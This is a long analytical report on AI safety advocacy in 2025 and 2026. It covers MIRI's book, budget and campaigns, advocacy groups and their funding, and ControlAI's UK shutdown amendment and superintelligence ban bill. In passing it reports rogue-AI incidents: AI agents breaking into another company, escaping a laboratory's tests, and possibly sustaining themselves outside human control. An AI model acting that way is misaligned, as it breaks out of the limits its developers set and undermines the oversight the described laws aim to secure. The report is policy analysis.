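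The most hostile review of the book was *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work. They begin by saying that their critics accuse them of destroying the world. They treat the book as the nearest thing to a standard text of AI doom and complain that no observation could refute it. Their financial interest is a reason to check this argument, but part of it holds up, since there is no superintelligence to observe yet. The book's narrower claim, that developers do not understand or reliably control the systems they train, can be tested now.

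In December, MIRI reported that its staff found strangers and friends more aware of the danger than before, and that newspapers now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence when covering AI companies. It also reported that various members of Congress had said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. MIRI wrote that it did not yet know how much of this would lead to action.

### The money

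MIRI's spending changed much less than its work did. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, peaking in 2020, when its team was largest, and expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. The turn to advocacy therefore redirected a fairly steady budget. This makes claim (C) more concrete, because the alternative was several million dollars' worth of alignment research every year. MIRI's middle estimate for 2026 was $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, most of which is now about governance.

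MIRI did not know whether the donors who had paid for its mathematical research would also pay for campaigning. It had not run a fundraiser since 2019, and in 2024 it warned that a poor response would force it to change its plans drastically. It set a goal of $6 million for December 2025. About 350 people gave $1.8 million, more than half of them for the first time, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had promised to match gifts, added $1.6 million. The $3.4 million total was 57% of the goal, but it was MIRI's largest fundraiser. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million in January to close the gap, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million shortly afterwards. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled.

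Together these gifts come to $16.3 million, or about two years of spending at the 2026 rate. Moskovitz gave about three-fifths of it, and the 350 December donors gave about a ninth. MIRI could therefore pay for advocacy, but mostly because Moskovitz agreed with it. Donors who approve of a strategy cannot tell any better than anyone else whether it works. During the fundraiser, a MIRI staff member told a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum that MIRI could offer no good comparison for judging its future projects, because it planned to try things it had not tried before. The staff member suggested that outsiders look at how MIRI had handled the book.

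### 2026: waves

In 2026 MIRI did much more of the "wave" work that it had put off. Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January. In the spring MIRI published an opinion piece in The Hill, a newspaper that covers Congress, and a guide for viewers of a new film about AI that included interviews with two MIRI staff members. By June it had started AI StopWatch, a news and analysis channel by its own writers, which it introduced to subscribers in *Announcing* (2026).

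MIRI also helped pay for an experiment unlike its usual work. In July, according to Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us*, nearly 60 video makers, many of them beginners, moved into a conference centre in Berkeley for a month. They stayed for free, but anyone who failed to post a video of at least 15 seconds by midnight each day had to leave. The videos could be on any subject. Yudkowsky and other specialists visited. The organizers hoped that the video makers and people who know about AI would learn from each other, and that one of the video makers might become a star. The format could reach people who would never open a book from MIRI, but videos on unrelated subjects may do nothing for AI policy, so view counts would be a poor measure of whether the money was well spent.

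The largest burst of attention came from outside MIRI, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September with a public warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. His post had more than 150 million views within days. In *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026), a Los Angeles Times columnist wrote that Yudkowsky had tried for years, "with little luck", to make the public see the urgency, and credited Coxon with the breakthrough. She then relied on Bensinger of MIRI to explain why even the developers do not control their systems' goals. This suggests that MIRI did not cause the attention, but that its years of explaining the danger made it useful to a journalist once the attention arrived.

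In its autumn newsletter, "Meeting the moment", MIRI announced that the global conversation on AI had begun. It attributed this to Coxon's resignation, calls from chief executives and over a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, and a series of incidents with rogue AI. None of these was a MIRI project. In a policy memo that autumn, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf, Scher wrote that MIRI had been warning of extinction for more than twenty years and that policymakers had learned of the danger only recently. If so, two decades of research and writing for specialists had reached very few people in government. The memo doesn't show how much of the recent change came from the book and the briefings and how much from the year's accidents.

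Other memos took up objections that legislators are likely to raise. One, credited to Rogero, who had joined as a writer in 2024, collected statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures to show that China has been willing to discuss global rules since at least 2017. It was a reply to those who, like Belrose, think a worldwide agreement very unlikely, though willingness to talk falls far short of accepting foreign inspection of its chips. The newest memo, out by early December, disputed the common idea that a company or government could simply shut down a rogue system, and warned that AI agents may soon be able to sustain themselves outside human control.

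The book's first anniversary fell eight days after Coxon's resignation. In a LessWrong post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's user name there) and Sabien (2026) gave away 1,000 electronic copies and asked how well the book had aged. They described the year's improvements in AI agents, then the summer's break-ins. These events supported the book's claim that developers cannot reliably control what they build, but they are much weaker evidence that this would lead to everyone's death.

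In late October Soares repeated MIRI's demand in an interview with the chief executive of The Atlantic, according to a summary in Mint, an Indian business newspaper. He wanted governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI but allow narrow systems for purposes such as cancer research and safer cars. This was still essentially the demand Duleba had published in 2024, as her strategy had promised. Soares put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 50%.

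### "Do Not Accept"

In November MIRI launched *Do not accept*, an advertising campaign with a film and a website. It imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to online without reading. According to the campaign, AI companies have signed visitors up to accept that AI is already escaping control, that its makers do not understand it and keep breaking their safety promises, that AI will very likely kill everyone, and that nobody can stop because someone else might build it first. Visitors can add their names to tell the companies that they refuse. In 2024 MIRI had ruled out grassroots work. Collecting names is not a protest, but it does ask the public to act together.

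The evidence on the site supports some of these clauses better than others. The evidence for broken promises includes Anthropic's documented decision in 2026 to drop its pledge to pause development that it could not make safe. The first item under the claim that AI will very likely kill everyone is the one-sentence statement of 2023, whose signatories did not call extinction likely. One of them, Geoffrey Hinton, has put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade at around 10%, according to Mint. A reader could easily take the headline, which is MIRI's opinion, for the signatories' view as well, an awkward choice for an organization that had based its strategy on complete candour.

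The film drew criticism from people who share its aim. In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, rcc (2026) cited a trade publication's report that MIRI would show the film in cinemas and advertise outdoors in New York. rcc welcomed the spending but doubted that the film would persuade anyone new to the subject. According to rcc, the film does not explain what superintelligence is, and viewers might confuse the word with Donald Trump's use of "Super Intelligence" for AI in general. It also presents superintelligence as a threat to everything people love without explaining why. rcc argued that an appeal to emotion usually shows a cause, lets people feel bad about it and then tells them how to prevent it. This film makes the audience feel bad about extinction, which everybody already opposes, and then tells them to stop superintelligence without connecting the two.

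Two readers defended the film. Caleb Biddulph thought that many people already distrust AI companies and know about murderous machines from *The Terminator*, and that they respond better when emotion comes before arguments. rcc replied that most people judge AI by bad customer-service chatbots, so comparing it to a film villain seems far-fetched to them. Seth Herd thought almost any advertisement was better than none, because if a cause never advertises, it looks like few people care about it.

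Their dispute is factual, and MIRI could test it, for instance by showing the film to some people and a different advertisement to others, then asking both groups what they think should be done. MIRI knew it needed this sort of evidence. Howe reported some trials of message testing in 2024, and a year later MIRI said it wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments and formats work.

The table compares MIRI's stated aims with the results by early December 2026, using the scale of outcomes from attention to an actual halt.

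| Stated aim | Result | Rung | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a website, a short book and an online reference (2024) | Website in early 2025, after missed dates; book and online supplement in September 2025 | None; this is work done | Anyone can check |
| Find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky (2024) | Soares and Bourgon do much of the talking to officials | None; this is work done | Soares's interviews are public; the division of work is MIRI's word alone |
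| Reach the general public (2024) | Bestseller rank and wide coverage; millions of views | Attention | Rank and coverage are public; the total of views is MIRI's word alone |
| Make people take the danger seriously (2024) | Staff find strangers more aware of it | Opinion, if true | MIRI's word alone |
| Make policymakers understand the danger (2024) | Sherman held up the book; a Canadian committee invited Bourgon | Attention | Public proceedings |
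| Make policymakers understand the danger (2024) | Members of Congress said privately that the book affected their thinking | Short of an endorsement | MIRI's word alone |
| Get governments to install an off switch (2024) | Research agenda, draft agreement and memos | None; this is preparation | Documents are public; officials' praise for them is MIRI's word alone |
| Shut down frontier AI development worldwide (2024) | No worldwide halt | Not reached | Anyone can check |

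## The new groups: demands, legal forms and money

MIRI chose in 2024 to leave protests and grassroots campaigns to other groups, and its tax status limits how much it may lobby. Several organizations now do this work, most of them young and some very small. They all think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about what to ask governments for and how frankly to explain their reasons.

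### What they ask for

Some groups want governments to make developers test their systems and disclose the results while development continues. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a bipartisan lobbying organization led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman. In 2025 it concentrated on bills that Congress was fairly likely to pass, such as those giving more money to the federal agency that writes voluntary standards for AI. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which closed that year, went further and asked Congress for compulsory audits. Encode, founded by young activists in 2020, and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the Action Fund, sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that the governor vetoed in 2024. The AI Policy Institute mainly commissions opinion polls and shows them to journalists and lawmakers.

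PauseAI wants a pause on frontier AI until developers can prove it is safe and governments can keep it under democratic control. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, after putting his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the danger. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Under the plan PauseAI UK describes, an international agency would decide when developers may build more powerful systems, and any large enough group of countries could veto the use of a superhuman system. PauseAI UK leaves the treaty text to organizations such as MIRI. Its organizers are glad that the group's name states their demand, because campaigners are always tempted to water down a message for quick gain. PauseAI US, which is legally separate, combines grassroots organizing with lobbying and legal action.

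ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti founded and runs, wants to prohibit superintelligence. It mostly briefs lawmakers, and has done so in Britain since November 2024. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on AGI and uses civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested some of them. Even donors who like advocacy may avoid such a group. *Where I am donating in 2024*, by a donor who had ranked many AI safety organizations, lists Stop AI among those the donor would not fund, although the list also includes several respectable think tanks. The Future of Life Institute, which asked for a six-month pause in 2023, has supported a prohibition of superintelligence since 2025.

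These demands are more alike than their slogans. The institute would lift its prohibition if scientists and the public agreed, so it is a pause with very demanding conditions. Groups with radical aims also work on small measures. PauseAI UK is campaigning for a law on developers' liability, and ControlAI advised on an amendment that would let the British government shut down data centres in an AI emergency. That power is close to MIRI's off switch, and CAIP wanted something very similar, though it never advocated a pause.

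The figures in the table come from the groups themselves, not from tax filings, and MIRI is there for comparison.

| Group | Founded | Main demand | Legal form | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000 | Worldwide halt | 501(c)(3) | $8 million planned for 2026 |
| PauseAI | May 2023 | Global pause | Federation of separate national organizations; PauseAI US is independent | Funding scenarios start at €200,000; the UK group costs about £100,000 a year |
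| CAIP | June 2023; closed 2025 | Compulsory audits of frontier AI | 501(c)(4) | Ten staff; at least $1.6 million a year |
| ControlAI | 2023 | Ban on superintelligence | Nonprofit | Seeks about $50 million a year |
| Public First Action | 2025 | Safeguards on AI; support for candidates who favour them | 501(c)(4) with political committees | More than $80 million raised by June 2026 |

### Why some organizations run two

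Americans who set up a nonprofit to influence policy usually choose between two sections of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) is an ordinary charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but it may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and do some election work, but its donors get no deduction. For a donor whose top tax rate is 35%, a $100,000 gift to a 501(c)(3) costs $65,000 after tax, while the same gift to a 501(c)(4) costs the full $100,000.

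Lobbying here means trying to influence particular legislation. MIRI can therefore tell the public as often as it likes that governments should halt AI development, but asking people to write to their senators about a bill counts toward its lobbying limit. Williams (2025), in *The Center for AI Policy has shut down*, puts the limit at about 20% of the budget. That is right for small charities, but on the sliding scale that US tax law offers, the share falls as the budget grows. On that scale, an organization with MIRI's $8 million budget could spend about $550,000 on lobbying, or 7%.

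An organization with enough money can have both forms, as ARI and the Center for AI Safety do. It lobbies through a 501(c)(4) and does its research and public education through a 501(c)(3), so that most of its donors can still take the deduction. The 501(c)(3) can also take money from foundations, companies that match their employees' gifts, and donor-advised funds (in which people set money aside for charity and take the deduction in advance), which often can't give to a 501(c)(4) or can do so only with difficulty. Williams estimates very roughly that these institutional donors provide 38% of American giving.

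CAIP had only a 501(c)(4). In 2025 it was trying to set up a partner charity, to which a donor had already pledged money, but delays at the IRS held up the gift.

### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP is the clearest failure among the new groups and the best documented, because two of its staff wrote long public accounts. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, wrote his in May 2025 while appealing for money to save it. Tristan Williams, a research fellow, wrote after it closed.

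Four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) in June 2023. It initially described its aim as a "stop button for AI". It proposed a federal authority that would monitor hardware, license advanced systems and have emergency powers to shut down frontier development. The founders wanted to get a law passed before the attention AI was getting in 2023 faded, and they told officials openly that they feared AI could cause human extinction. Much of the original team left soon after CAIP made its first professional hires that winter. Green-Lowe, whom the founders had hired to write legislation, ended up also managing the staff and raising money.

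CAIP published a model bill in April 2024 and rewrote it a year later to appeal more to Republicans, shifting much of the government agency's role to private auditors. Developers of the most advanced systems would have needed an independent audit, and a small federal office could have blocked a system's release if it found the audit inadequate. Wholesalers would have had to report sales of at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter, partly so that the government would know who owned the chips if it ever wanted to stop AI development quickly.

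Green-Lowe thought that a worldwide moratorium would probably protect people better than audits, but he saw no way to get one. When CAIP mentioned a pause or a ban, he wrote, congressional staff responded with "blank stares" and soon ended the meeting. When it talked about audits, they invited it back. This is evidence against Duleba's view that only the full message would persuade politicians. But it is one lobbyist's impression from a year before AI accidents made the news, and it is based on short meetings with staff who had often never heard the argument.

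By May 2025 CAIP had held 406 meetings in Congress. It had two lobbyists to cover 535 members and about 250 committees and subcommittees. Green-Lowe estimated that a typical congressional aide had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so a single half-hour meeting could double that. CAIP also held briefings on subjects that aides already cared about, such as education and music, and once brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate the dangers of AI.

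Three congressional offices accepted CAIP's changes to their draft bills, such as one to make safety officials financially independent, but none of the bills passed. CAIP won't name the offices because that would break Washington etiquette. It also endorsed about a dozen bills, and was the only organization listed as a supporter of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million towards checks on people who order synthetic DNA. This work fell well short of binding law, and Williams admits that nobody really knows what difference CAIP made.

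In 2024 several donors wrote CAIP six-figure cheques after a half-hour call, and Green-Lowe needed about 80 hours to find a new employee but only one hour to raise the money for that person's salary. In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half, and in May it had about $150,000 left, enough for roughly one month. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, turned it down, as did Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and five others, including MIRI, which was also short of money for its own campaign. According to Green-Lowe, none of them offered specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some had stopped believing that politics was a good way to promote AI safety, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding.

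Williams had expected to find that funders disliked advocacy in general, but people who knew them persuaded him that CAIP's own mistakes mattered more than he had thought. It had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that did not suit them. Two founders had left early, according to a former colleague because they had lost confidence that Congress would pass significant legislation within a few years. Other advocacy groups found money at the same time, including ARI, which received large grants from Open Philanthropy. Williams still thinks that funders set the bar for advocacy too high, partly because they employ four times as many people with research backgrounds as with advocacy experience. The grants to ARI fit his explanation, but funders may simply have liked ARI's more moderate demands or trusted its leaders more.

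Green-Lowe blamed a general preference for research. He used the websites of American organizations and their employees' LinkedIn profiles to count the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on AI governance and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He left out technical alignment researchers and CAIP's own ten staff, who were about to lose their jobs. Adding the ten to the advocates would lower the ratio to about three. He had an obvious interest in the result and did not publish the underlying list, though he offered to show it to people with a good reason. Still, some of his choices lowered the ratio, such as leaving out the large British research institutes. Williams thinks the ratio is nearer five to one, or thirteen to one with technical research included. His best guess is that direct advocacy received $20 million of the roughly $800 million a year spent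 on AI safety, or 2.5%, though he thinks the share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%.

Green-Lowe compared researchers to surveyors and advocates to carpenters. A surveyor who lays out plots for a thousand carpenters is well worth hiring, but two friends who want to build a house would be foolish to have one of them do nothing but survey. The comparison holds only if the purpose of research is to supply advocates with ideas, and much research on AI governance also serves regulators, standards bodies and the laboratories themselves. Thiergart thought such research would achieve more than campaigning. A field with three researchers for every advocate may have too few advocates, but the ratio alone isn't enough to decide claim (C), that campaigning was a better use of people and money than research.

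Green-Lowe's better argument was about timing. He thought that Congress had panicked in the spring of 2023 and that the AI safety movement had wasted the opportunity because it had neither a concrete policy nor a network in Washington. CAIP was meant to have both ready for the next alarm. The next alarm came in July 2026, about a year after CAIP closed, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Representative Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days after the companies disclosed the incident. CAIP was no longer there to ask for such a bill. Its earlier meetings may have helped, but their influence would be very hard to trace.

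### Who pays

Much of the money for advocacy comes from a few rich people. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provides most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supported CAIP more than once, matched donations to MIRI and helped fund Encode. Dustin Moskovitz, MIRI's largest recent donor, is also the main donor to Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which funded both of ARI's organizations. The Future of Life Institute also makes grants, including to Encode. Small donors matter less, including at MIRI. PauseAI UK, which had money only until the middle of 2026, reported that individuals had given about £5,000 towards its yearly budget of £100,000.

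The Stanford Review, a student newspaper hostile to these groups, takes such connections as evidence of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown. Its article traces shared donors, past jobs and friendships behind the open letter that Encode helped organize and 1,300 employees of AI laboratories signed in July 2026. The connections are real and mostly public. They make it likely that the groups talk to each other and would explain their quick response, but they are not evidence that anyone planned the break-in. The article is also careless in places, for example in calling Tallinn the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had several founders.

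The connection between donors and AI companies is more awkward. A commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal suspected that funders with investments in AI companies prefer projects that won't slow those companies down, but acknowledged that Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had supported CAIP anyway. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked what would happen to the field if the leading laboratories lost 80% of their value within two years. The OpenAI Foundation and employees of those laboratories have become important donors, and Chen suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes also depend heavily on AI. One reader replied that money might matter much less in such a world. A successful halt would probably cause a similar loss, so campaigners for a halt are funded by wealth that their success would reduce. Donors' financial stake in AI could influence which groups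 get money even if everyone acts in good faith.

In 2026 a lot of new money arrived, most visibly for elections. At the end of June, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that $20 million of the group's total had come in the previous ten days. The $80 million is four times Williams' guess at the whole field's annual spending on direct advocacy. The organizers attributed the surge to a backlash against super PACs (political committees that may spend without limit on elections) that had opposed candidates who favour regulation. In October, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) described the same trend. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) noted that the main super PAC opposing regulation had reported no new donations for a quarter.

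Donors who had seemed unwilling to fund advocacy in 2025 evidently gave a great deal when there was an election to win and an opponent to beat, but they mainly funded moderate demands. According to The Stanford Review, most of the money for Public First, the organization behind one of these committees, comes from Anthropic, which builds frontier AI itself and has no plans to ban it. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) argued in late November that grassroots groups were still badly short of money and needed it within weeks. The groups wrote most of Gates's survey themselves and nobody checked their claims, but the $20 million that Public First Action raised in ten days would fund PauseAI UK for more than a century.

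In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, ControlAI's leaders Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate that $50 million a year would give them a concrete chance of achieving an international ban within a few years. Donors who worry about AI clearly have that much, but so far they have been readier to spend it on American candidates.

### Broader coalitions

Advocates have also tried to gain influence by recruiting people from outside AI safety. People as different as Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry signed the Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 statement against superintelligence.

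*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) followed in March, and about forty organizations endorsed it. They included the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, as well as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. ControlAI, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute also endorsed it, but MIRI did not. All of the endorsers agree that humans should stay in charge of AI, but many took up the subject out of concern for jobs or children rather than fear of extinction. This gives the AI safety groups allies with members in every congressional district, but it also means that the coalition may settle for a law on chatbots or layoffs.

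The institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre also helped to start the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organizations on four continents. The coalition wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair", a goal hardly anyone opposes. Much of its programme, such as building better AI systems and creating demand for them, has little to do with superintelligence.

Some campaigners focus on conservatives. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who helped build the Tea Party movement, and his wife Randan try to interest Republicans, parents and faith leaders in AI safety. In *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, an interview with Shapira, they defended small laws and protests against data centres as ways to build a coalition that could later regulate superintelligence. Shapira, who wants faster action, doubted this would work in time. Their work at least reduces the risk, which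 Belrose warned of, that AI becomes one party's cause.

The creators' campaign, which Team Human began on 3 October 2026 with support from the Center for AI Safety, has the largest audience. Video makers asked their followers to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and the center will deliver the signatures to legislators. Unlike the center's one-sentence statement of 2023, the call makes a demand, though it does not specify how much slower development should be or for how long. The center says the creators have a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers, but that total counts people who follow several creators more than once and includes subscribers who did not watch the videos. That autumn the center also ran a songwriting contest about life with AI, with $25,000 in prizes, and held a retreat for actors and entertainment executives.

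## ControlAI and PauseAI compared with earlier campaigns

Counts of signatures and marchers mean little without a comparison to what earlier campaigns achieved. Of the new groups still campaigning, ControlAI has the best documented record. In December 2024 its staff began writing to British politicians they had never met. They asked for a meeting, explained why AI might cause human extinction, and invited each politician to sign a public statement.

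In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, two members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, compared ControlAI's results with those of eight other British campaigns. They concluded that ControlAI's outreach was among the fastest and most economical in recent British politics. They also thought that giving it more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

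### Signatures per year

By 5 May 2026, after about sixteen months, ControlAI had 125 signatories. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, with about three staff working on them. Of the politicians it met who did not already support the campaign, about 48.5% signed afterwards. That rate is high, but it covers only politicians who agreed to meet, and those who think the subject is nonsense seldom do.

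ControlAI also gives ordinary people tools for writing to their representatives. Its roughly 50,000 British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails. lgonza and the co-author attribute five to ten signatures to these emails, or at most one for every 1,000 sent, so nearly all of the campaign's success came from talking to politicians.

The most similar of the eight campaigns is Zero Hour, a small group that has sought support for a Climate and Nature Bill since 2020. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began in 2005, is the most encouraging, because it ended in the Climate Change Act. Its supporters in Parliament signed an early day motion, which MPs use to show support and the House almost never debates. The People's Pledge campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union.

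| Campaign | Signatories | All signatories per year | MPs per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 in 16 months | 94 | about 35 | No law |
| Zero Hour | 246 in about 5.5 years | 45 | 35 | No law |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs in 12 months | 87 | 87 | Parliament legislated for a referendum in 2015 |
| Big Ask | 412 MPs in 3.5 years | 118 | 118 | Climate Change Act, 2008 |

Counting only members of the UK Parliament, ControlAI gained about 70 signatories a year, still faster than Zero Hour. Its full count makes it look about twice as fast as Zero Hour, whose supporters all sit at Westminster, but that count includes members of the devolved legislatures, who cannot vote on a British AI law. The two campaigns are level among MPs. ControlAI's remaining lead comes entirely from the House of Lords, whose members never face an election and can only delay most bills.

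lgonza and the co-author write that ControlAI had fewer resources than any comparable campaign, but their own figures don't support this. Zero Hour had one or two people working on Parliament, and ControlAI had three. For each year of staff time, ControlAI gained about 31 signatories and Zero Hour somewhere between 22 and 45.

ControlAI had a harder subject than Zero Hour or the People's Pledge. When Zero Hour began, Parliament had already passed the Climate Change Act, adopted a net zero emissions target and declared a climate emergency. Boris Johnson backed the People's Pledge within ten days, and polls already showed that most voters wanted a referendum. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator in the world, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. ControlAI still matched Zero Hour's rate among MPs, which is an achievement on an unfamiliar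 and rather frightening subject.

The Big Ask enlisted 64% of all MPs, compared with about 7% for ControlAI. An early day motion lapses at the end of the parliamentary session, so most of those 412 MPs probably signed in the first eighteen months. The true rate would then be more than twice the one in the table. Some 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organizations joined the coalition. The government announced a climate bill in November 2006, before the campaign was two years old. At a comparable age, ControlAI had good contacts in Parliament but far less public support.

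The comparison is also limited because its eight campaigns, chosen for variety, are all well known and relatively successful. Two of them did not recruit members of Parliament, since Greenpeace collected pledges from voters and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from local councillors. Matching the speed of famous campaigns is a demanding standard, but it doesn't show how often a campaign with 125 signatures ends in a law. Estimating that would require a list of every campaign that once had about 100 supporters in Parliament, including the forgotten ones.

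The authors acknowledge a potential conflict of interest. Some of ControlAI's staff founded and belong to Torchbearer Community, and ControlAI supplied many of the figures and could comment on the draft. The number of signatories is fairly reliable because politicians signed publicly, but the conversion rate and staff numbers rely on ControlAI's own reporting. The conflict matters most for the conclusion about funding. The authors measured how quickly politicians signed but did not estimate how much a signature reduces the risk of extinction, so even fully accurate figures could not show that the campaign is cost-effective.

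The statement says that scientists and chief executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It then asks Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Labour made that promise in its manifesto, which LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quotes, so a Labour MP who signs is asking the government to do what the party told voters it would do. Signing endorses one of ControlAI's demands, but it does not commit anyone to the main one, a ban on superintelligence.

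### The shutdown amendment

Some signatories soon tried to change the law. On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed a new clause for the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules for protecting essential computer systems. ControlAI had helped draft the clause. Seven other Labour MPs, two Conservatives, an independent and Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru added their names to it.

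*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during an emergency. An emergency required a compromised computer network, an AI system that had caused or contributed to the compromise, and a resulting catastrophic risk, such as severe harm to human life or large-scale disruption of essential services. The minister would have had seven days to explain the order to Parliament. Data centre operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises.

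But the clause applies only if a substantial number of people in Britain, or the operators of essential services, can use the AI system at fault. Read literally, it excludes an unreleased model that breaks out of a laboratory's own tests, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents the clause as possibly the first legal definition of superintelligence. The word appears only in a list of subjects that ministers would have had to cover in a report every six months. The clause would not have restricted the development of superintelligence.

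MPs debated the clause on 16 June together with many other proposed changes (transcript in Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). They voted on three amendments (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The Liberal Democrats backed one that would have required a strategy on dependence on foreign technology, and it lost by 255 votes to 77. With eleven co-sponsors, the clause had little chance against a majority that size.

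The shutdown power did not get into the bill in the Commons. By about the start of September, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones was proposing a similar power in the Lords. He described it as a last resort and a democratically accountable way to halt a runaway system before it compromised critical infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government rejected the idea. *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, a Mondaq commentary for legal readers, takes the rejection as a sign that a kill switch needs international agreement on when and how to use it. That is true of a model with copies in several countries, but less true of a British data centre that an AI system is using to attack British hospitals, the kind of case Sobel's clause covered.

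### A bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had written. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. It is a private member's bill, meaning one brought by an MP who isn't a minister, and few of these become law. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, covered Sobel's bill alongside an American bill with a similar aim.

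A ban on superintelligence needs a definition of it, and researchers do not agree on one. Most define superintelligence by comparing it with human ability. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* instead defines it as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because of its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". These authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

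This definition has an advantage in court, since prosecutors would not need to prove that a machine is smarter than people. It also has some odd consequences. A narrow system that was good only at breaking into police and military networks might count as a superintelligence. The definition would also exclude a system that surpassed every scientist but could not endanger the authorities, though it is hard to imagine such a system.

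A definition based on effects is also hard to enforce in time, because nobody can be sure what a system could do to the army until it acts. The drafters therefore added controls on three kinds of precursor.

- Resources: ministers would have to include computing power, and large suppliers would keep a register of who uses it and for what.
- Skills: these are cyberattack, the manipulation of people, the acquisition of money, and the development of dangerous technologies such as biological weapons, in each case without meaningful human direction. Ministers would prescribe precautions to stop developers from improving these skills in their systems.
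- Accelerants: the bill names one, the automation of AI research itself. Pursuing it intentionally would be a crime.

The last two would affect companies long before anyone built a superintelligence. Both reckless and deliberate development would be offences, and a court would presume a substantial risk if a developer's work had materially improved one of the listed skills. Good intentions or compliance with a voluntary safety code would not be a defence. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would also order the destruction of the model.

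As written, the bill would stop much of the current work at the leading laboratories, so it is closer to a halt on frontier AI than its title suggests. However, it would apply only in Britain, and most of that work happens in America. One of the bill's three purposes is to make progress towards an international prohibition.

ControlAI's published text also has some careless cross-references. One clause sets the penalty for an offence under section 13(7), although the offence is in section 13(9). A parliamentary committee could easily correct such mistakes. The bill is still the kind of complete proposal that robo complained was missing in 2024, one that a politician could introduce when the opportunity arose. ControlAI had it ready within weeks of the summer's break-ins.

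### What the government answered

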